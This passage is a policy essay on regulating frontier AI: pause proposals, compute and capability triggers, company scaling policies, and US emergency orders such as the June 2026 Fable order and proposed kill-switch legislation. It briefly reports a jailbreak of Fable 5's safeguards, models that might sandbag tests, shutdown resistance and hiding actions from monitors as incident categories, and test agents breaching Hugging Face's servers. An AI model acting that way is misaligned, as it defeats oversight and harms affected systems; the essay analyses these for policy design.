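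Restriction would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Miotti argues that most useful research, such as cancer detection, does not depend on building ever larger models. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, because general-purpose models do much more useful work, including finding the software flaws that defenders need to repair. A pause would delay the improvements that larger models might bring, and a permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers later learned to control it.

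### Verification

To enforce a halt, governments would need to know who is training which models. Miotti thinks they could, because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips and only a few data centres have enough of them. Inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear arms control and eventually monitor the chips directly. Developers would still need these chips even though, as Kapoor and Narayanan rightly say, the training techniques are public.

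The chips, however, will become less of an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each year training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient and chips 1.4 times more cost-effective. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations to train today would need only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of 3.5 a year, or more than 40 in three years.

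Miotti accepts that the threshold would have to change as techniques improved. Each reduction would cover more companies and data centres, so inspectors would have more to check every year. A limit on computing power could probably hold for some years, which may be enough for a pause but is a poor basis for a permanent ban. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what the computers were doing as well as how many there were.

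### The politics

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Landes doubts that they would all vote for 20-year prison terms, and the bill would still face procedural hurdles in the Senate. Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, called for a more measured approach.

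Supporters reply that opinion is moving their way. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Employees at several leading laboratories, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, have endorsed the bill. Axios noted that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centres, so a coalition against AI might cross party lines. Aroneanu expects the resistance to regulation to "break dramatically".

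This is decent evidence that voters want the government to do something, but people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban any of it. Miotti cites a British poll in which 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. That question bears much more directly on restricting development, but his own organisation commissioned the poll.

### A stricter starting point

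Few of these people reject staged rules altogether, and of their proposals, only the permanent ban on superintelligence has no later stage. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress is slow. They also ask companies to adopt if-then commitments until the regulations are ready. Miotti rejects such commitments, but his plan has stages too. It would leave small models alone, require proof of safety for larger ones, and reserve the largest for the consortium. The Sanders–Casar pause would give way to case-by-case approval, and Aroneanu wants a halt to give Congress time to write something better.

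Amodei has himself called for a slowdown, and most of them therefore disagree with him mainly about what a developer may do while evidence of safety is missing. His June proposal would let the developer continue until someone found an unacceptable risk, while theirs would require it to wait for that evidence. Waiting makes most sense when a mistake could be permanent and officials can identify the activity in advance, as when a company lets an AI system design its successor with little human supervision. The case for halting every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is much weaker, since many of them would differ little from models that people already use.

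## Can a trigger give warning in time?

Most of these proposals depend on a trigger. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically, Amodei's proposal needs a point at which the government may block a model, and Winter and Bullock's needs some sign that the time for preparation is over. A trigger helps only if it leaves people enough time to respond, and AI companies have been learning since 2023 how hard that is to achieve.

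### If-then commitments

The best-developed triggers are in AI companies' if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds that the developer should delay the model if the protection is not ready. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

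These commitments are attractive mainly because people can accept them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect strong protections soon, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will expect to pay for little more than some tests. The commitments also help developers plan, since a developer that expects a dangerous ability in two years knows how long it has to build the safeguards.

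Karnofsky (2024) calls capability X a tripwire, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposes some tests for choosing one. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, with a plausible account of how it leads to harm. The damage should have a real possibility of exceeding $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of exceeding $10 billion. The protections should also be difficult to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Karnofsky leaves out AI-assisted fraud because he thinks banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases, before the losses became enormous.

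His six candidate tripwires are help with basic chemical and biological weapons, help with advanced ones, automation of AI research, much cheaper political persuasion, hacking at the level of a top intelligence service, and a dramatic increase in the discovery of software flaws. He thinks the case that the damage would be very high is probably weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some of the others. But hacking became a serious problem in 2026, before anyone had shown that AI could guide a novice to a working biological weapon.

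### One tripwire worked through

Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and very few of those want to make one. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging messages, photographs and video. If a model could coach as well as the expert, everyone with access to the model would have that help.

Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that gives a novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as more than 10%, and a novice as someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has about $50,000 and six months. To indicate the possible damage, he notes that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

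Since nobody can lawfully test this with a real weapon, testers could ask volunteers to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen. Half would have access to the model, and the rest would have only search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky calls the hardest feasible test a "limit eval". If a model passes it, no practical test remains that could show the model lacks the dangerous ability, so he thinks the developer should assume the model may have that ability.

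Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use quicker tests, such as questions about biology. These tests can reassure people about weak models, because a model that fails them is unlikely to be good at guiding someone through months of laboratory work. They are much less useful once models pass them, because answering questions is easier than providing that guidance.

Once a model reaches the tripwire, its developer must reliably keep determined users from getting the dangerous advice and make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could steal the model's weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, so it would have to stop training before the model reached the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore wants a buffer, with the protections starting when tests suggest that the model is close to having the dangerous ability.

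Karnofsky accepts that this method does not suit harms that build up through many small incidents, and that today's list may omit the most important danger. He also suggests that voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company abandon them if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. The clause is understandable, but it would apply in the kind of race that makes the protections most necessary.

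### Compute, capability, incident and revenue triggers

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply early because developers can estimate the number of calculations before training begins. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶.

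Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because algorithms keep improving and later changes can make a finished model more capable without another large training run. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model will also catch many harmless ones. The EU sensibly treats its threshold as a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the rules to a model below the threshold by designating it.

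Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, though they can overstate or understate it. The developer also has a financial reason not to find a dangerous ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic came to see this incentive as a flaw in its own policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause.

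An incident is harder to dispute than a test result, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. It can still warn of something worse, as the Hugging Face breach did. An incident trigger also works only if somebody notices the incident and reports it.

Revenue is easy for an auditor to check but a poor warning of danger, because a company usually earns money from a model only after releasing it. It is more useful for deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty than for deciding when the duty should begin.

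Combining these triggers therefore makes sense. A compute threshold could determine which developers must test their models, and the results could determine what protections the models need. If the tests missed something, a serious incident would trigger the protections. A legislature would still have to provide for updating the thresholds.

### The timing condition

A trigger works only if the lead time, between the trigger being met and the danger arriving, is long enough:

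lead time ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to put protections in place

Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant capability doubles every four months and the trigger is set at one quarter of the dangerous level. The capability then has to double twice to become dangerous, which gives a lead time of eight months. In general, if the capability doubles every *d* months and the trigger is set at a fraction *f* of the dangerous level, the lead time is *d* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

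If a developer tests its models every six months, a model could cross the line the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, leaving only two of the eight months to decide what to do and do it. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024, with earlier tests if its measure of effective compute (which counts better algorithms as extra computing power) rose fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This is a good reason for the change, but the longer interval can still use up lead time.

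If the whole response takes 24 months, the capability will double six times before it is complete, so the trigger has to be at 1/64 of the dangerous level. A response that took three years, about as long as the EU needed to pass the AI Act, would require a trigger at 1/512. If progress is slower, the trigger can be much higher. With a doubling time of seven months, a trigger at 1/4 of the dangerous level would give 14 months of warning, and a 24-month response would need a trigger at about 1/11.

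An earlier trigger will also produce more false alarms. Progress may stall before the capability becomes dangerous, or the capability may prove less useful to criminals than it looked. Suppose each doubling has a 90% chance of happening on schedule, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the capability reaches the dangerous level when expected.

| Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Lead time | Chance that the danger arrives on schedule | Chance that it does not |
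|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 months | 90% | 10% |
| 1/4 | 8 months | 81% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 16 months | 66% | 34% |
| 1/64 | 24 months | 53% | 47% |

With these numbers, a government that needed two years to respond would be wrong nearly half the time. Some of the mistaken alarms would only be early, but to companies and voters they would look much the same as false ones. A government could tolerate far more of them if its first response were modest, such as more frequent tests, than if it halted development each time.

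The government could also respond faster. Suppose hiring testers, writing rules and building safeguards takes 18 of the 24 months, and the government and developers do this work beforehand. The response then takes six months, and the trigger can rise from one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level to just over a third. This is perhaps the best argument for building capacity first, because a government that is ready can wait for better evidence.

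The arithmetic works only if someone can measure what fraction of the dangerous level a model has reached. This is possible for computing power and perhaps for the length of task a model can complete, but nobody knows what would count as a quarter of the ability to coach a bioterrorist. Anthropic originally wanted its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure in October 2024.

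Even an accurate buffer would have lasted less time as progress accelerated. In the latest version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last less than five months.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2026

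OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September it concluded that another model, Astra, had reached "Critical", its highest level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A government that had taken "High" as its warning of "Critical" would therefore have had about seven months to act. About six of those would have gone to writing licensing rules alone if it had used the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department. The seven months is only a rough measure of how fast the danger grew, because OpenAI set both levels and judged when models reached them. But it is probably the best public example of how little time may separate two thresholds.

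The consequences of reaching "Critical" had also changed. In 2024 Karnofsky quoted an OpenAI rule that the company would continue developing only models rated "high" or below after safeguards, which would have paused work on any model still rated "critical". By 2026 OpenAI had revised the framework containing this rule, and it responded to Astra's rating with stronger safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold.

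In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated "Critical", to a small group of vetted customers. It said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had also used it to find 81 serious Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had begun to fix. Releasing the model to defenders may well have been right, but outsiders cannot rely on a threshold if the company can change the consequences when a model gets close to it.

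OpenAI's thresholds did have some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published two weeks before the final rating, attributed the company's stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence about Astra. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial cost for a company that spends so much on computing. Because the breach and the capability test prompted the response together, it is hard to tell whether the test alone would have been enough.

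Tests can also stop giving useful readings. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In May 2026 it warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because the strongest models had reached the limit of its existing tasks. A legal trigger at 40 hours would have been useless until someone developed and checked longer tasks, which also takes time.

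### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework of this kind, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Karnofsky, who had done much to promote if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

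Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Under the timing condition, this means that detection alone took longer than the gap between models.

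Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels of its policy alone. It cited a RAND report that said the strongest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

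Anthropic's main argument in the policy itself was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious problem, but Anthropic conceded that it had not yet arisen. The company abandoned the pledge because it thought the problem was likely.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company grades its progress publicly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. This work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and a company will find it much easier to finish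 a research project early than to hold back a product.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought that withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it just before a release.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, because the company would have given something up by pausing. They doubted that a report would have the same effect if the company called the risk unacceptable in it and then justified releasing the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting similar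 reports.

But the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. It included an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in 2024 so it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. They had never expected the company to pause, and on balance they preferred the new policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argued that if the problem was competition, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Anthropic partly addressed this criticism with its legislative proposal in June.

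A law could solve the competition problem because it would bind every developer in the country, but the tests would still be ambiguous. Legislators would have to decide what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic faced this question in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons without being certain that it needed them. This worked reasonably well because the protections were affordable. It will be much harder to persuade anyone to halt development on equally uncertain evidence, so a law should probably require less proof for safeguards than for a halt.

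The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard a trigger can be to word. Anthropic had revised the threshold again by July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet it is for AI to progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. The company may act on a forecast, but if it waits to observe the doubling, the acceleration will already have begun.

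Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, including when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they have all made strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Amodei said he could extend the planned six-week delay if he was not satisfied with the company's safety and security progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei also wrote that month that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible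 nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding trigger, and a flexible policy may have made it easier to respond to a danger that the old thresholds did not cover well. But people outside Anthropic could not have predicted the delay from its policy, and they cannot check whether the company has met the condition for ending it.

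### Bank capital and pandemic bonds

Governments and international bodies have used triggers before. Congress created prompt corrective action for American banks in 1991, after regulators had let failing savings and loan associations stay open while their losses grew. The trigger is a fall in a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank that falls below the required level must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it within 90 days.

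The consequences are strong and largely automatic, but the trigger often comes too late. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed banks that had gone through the process since 2008 because their capital was falling. It found that every one that then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls, and by the time it does fall, the bank may be beyond rescue.

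Most regulators thought the system encouraged banks to raise capital and helped regulators close failed banks in an orderly way. The GAO found that measures such as earnings and loan quality helped predict failure, so it recommended adding an earlier trigger. Capital requirements also gave little warning at Silicon Valley Bank, which still met them shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

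The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a different fault. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds to investors, who received high interest but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but nearly all of them were in that country, so the bonds released no money. A separate cash fund provided some help.

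For COVID-19, the conditions for a payout included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. According to the World Bank, the outbreak met all the conditions on 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. The bonds and related insurance contracts paid out about $196 million, shared among 64 countries. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued in 2019 that the bonds were badly designed for Ebola. The facility closed in 2021, and the World Bank dropped its plans for a successor.

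The bonds had strict conditions partly to protect investors from false alarms, which made the trigger difficult to dispute but also very slow. Anthropic's legislative proposal has a similar weakness where it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone has died or been injured. The banks' experience shows that strong, automatic consequences do not make up for a measure that registers trouble late. Both systems also had an advantage that AI lacks, because accountants have long known how to measure capital and doctors know how to count deaths.

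### Testing a trigger before relying on it

The GAO was able to compare its indicators with hundreds of bank failures. AI has no such record of catastrophes, but researchers could test proposed triggers on milestones that models have already passed. For example, they could run a test on models that came before the first one to break into a simulated company network on its own, and see how many months of warning it would have given. They should also count the models that would have set off the trigger without leading to anything dangerous. A test that gave good warning of several milestones would deserve more trust, though it might still fail on a new kind of danger.

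Another check would be to give two independent teams the same models and the same written threshold. If the teams often disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold, it would be too vague for a law. Some of the models should have a known dangerous ability that their developers had trained them to hide, since a trigger is of little use if a model can avoid it by deliberately doing badly on tests.

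The people who have to respond need practice too. A developer and a government agency could run a drill with a model that both treated as dangerous, and time how long it took to detect the ability, reach a decision and put the protections in place. If the drill took ten months and the trigger gave only eight months' warning, they would know they had to set the trigger earlier or respond faster.

The most convincing evidence that a trigger can give warning in time would be a case in which a developer gave up something valuable because a published threshold required it, and outsiders could confirm that the protections were ready before the danger arrived. The safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are probably the closest example so far. To judge such cases, outsiders would need to know when a model crossed each threshold, when the developer detected this, when it decided what to do, and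 when the protections were in place. A law could require developers to publish these dates.

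## Can emergency powers be both fast and limited?

Even a well-placed trigger will miss some dangers, and a government that learns of a danger late may have days to respond instead of months. It then needs an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict or stop a model at short notice. Officials who move that fast will sometimes get the facts wrong, and some may use the power against a company they dislike. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an emergency order even though the United States had no law written for such orders.

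### The Fable order

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. that Friday to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

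Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named a kind of risk but no event that had raised it.

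The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained that the government had described its evidence only verbally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it.

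Britain's AI Security Institute had more worrying results from its attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's testers, said his team had drawn malicious answers from the model within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic replied that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Officials could have argued that such quick progress made a universal jailbreak likely, which would have been a better case than the one in Lutnick's letter. It was unclear whether they had relied on the British results.

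Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI, the department's testing office, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and their replacements, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. This is only Anthropic's account, though, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

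### The legal basis

American export law restricts what companies may send abroad. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before. The other lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

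Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request and gets a reply, but never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies had relied on three Commerce opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, for the view that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

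The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export. The order's worldwide scope was also hard to justify, because it covered Canadians as fully as Russians even though the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries.

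Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with much less to decide. The order worked despite its weak legal basis because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and few companies would risk prison for their staff to test whether the order was lawful.

### The terms of release

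The first relief came after two weeks, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Commerce spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security", but did not explain the evidence.

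On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing restrictions and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

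Anthropic made a longer list of commitments. It offered designated officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. It also trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

Other developers could infer that the government might use its powers against them too. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in the June executive order. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

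The order caused disruption well beyond its stated scope. Americans lost both models even though it did not apply to them. Defenders lost a tool they had been using to find and repair flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Businesses had to trace every internal tool that called the models indirectly, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised. The suspension lasted too long to fall under the usual contract terms on brief outages, but not long enough to trigger many termination clauses. Some disruption continued after the models returned, because the new safeguard interrupts harmless programming work more often.

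The order was fast but limited only in name, since it had no end date and the company had no clear way to get it lifted except by negotiating.

### Powers written for the purpose

On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), covering his evidence, the warning he had given Anthropic and the criteria for restoring access. Three of the four later sponsored bills that would create emergency powers. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin backed the FRONTIER Act, while Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August.

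| Clause | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Finding | An "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | A "covered incident" has occurred | For safety measures, serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, after an evaluation; for a restriction or recall, that it is necessary and appropriate |
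| Reach | Development, release and internal use | Systems that a company offers to others and that meet cost and revenue tests | Models on the EU market |
| Speed | Immediate; the Secretary can skip notice if the danger is too close | Immediate; no prior notice required | No deadline; normally at least 10 working days for the developer to respond, less if urgent |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, with unlimited renewals | No expiry | No expiry |
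| Review | Departmental hearing; a federal court after the final order | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | EU courts, within two months |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day, with prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FRONTIER bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order the same day she learned that criminals had found a way to use a model against hospitals. She would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and explain in writing why she could not give the developer notice. Congress would get a copy within three days.

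The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. She would have to show that adequate evidence supported her order. She could then issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. If she used all the time available, the model could be off the market for 135 days before she had to look at the facts again.

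This procedure would have improved on the June order in nearly every respect. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The Fable order lasted 18 days. A Secretary could impose the same restriction under section 8, negotiate concessions and lift it just as quickly, without a court reviewing whether the evidence was good enough.

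The bill's definition of urgency is also loose. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, that includes a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm be likely to occur before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

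Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors evidently meant to stop officials from improvising with other laws. But Lutnick's stated reason for using export controls in June was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A later Secretary could claim that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk and use export controls again. A better clause would cover any order that withdraws a released model from the general public, whatever reason officials give.

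Whether the Fable bypass would have met the bill's test is debatable. The relevant danger is help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic would say that other companies' models offered the same help to anyone. The Secretary could reply that the bill's exception for public information applies only if people could find the information outside AI models of this kind. Legislators should settle this before a dispute arises, because rival developers will often have models with similar abilities.

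The powers in the EU AI Act suit supervision better than emergencies. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and hold a "structured dialogue" with its developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, apparently without a full evaluation first. The Act calls such measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. In urgent cases it can shorten the hearing, so an order can come quickly, but the Act sets no limit on how long the order lasts.

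### An incident that begins in a test

The Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger than the FRONTIER Act in one sense, because something has to go wrong first. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The Fable bypass probably would not have counted, because a model that helps a user find software flaws is doing what the user wants, and nobody reported damage on that scale.

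The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", presumably to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, which is a sensible aim. But the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu and Moran cited when they announced the bill, began in an internal OpenAI test. Their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out.

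HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the breach would fall outside the law entirely. One could argue that the law would cover it, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say the agents were still trying to complete the test when they broke in.

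OpenAI would have a second defence for one of the models involved, because it had not released that model. The bill covers companies that make a system available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and an unreleased model has earned nothing. A strict reading of the revenue test would exempt even a public model such as Fable 5 until the year after its release, when it may no longer be the most dangerous one. Homeland Security could solve this by defining the technology as a whole family of models, since the bill lets it update that definition by rule.

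The bill therefore probably would not cover the Hugging Face breach. The department could not fix the testing exclusion by rule, because it can update the definitions of the companies and the technology but not of the incidents. Congress could fix it by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a model affects any system outside the test. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by covering development and internal use directly.

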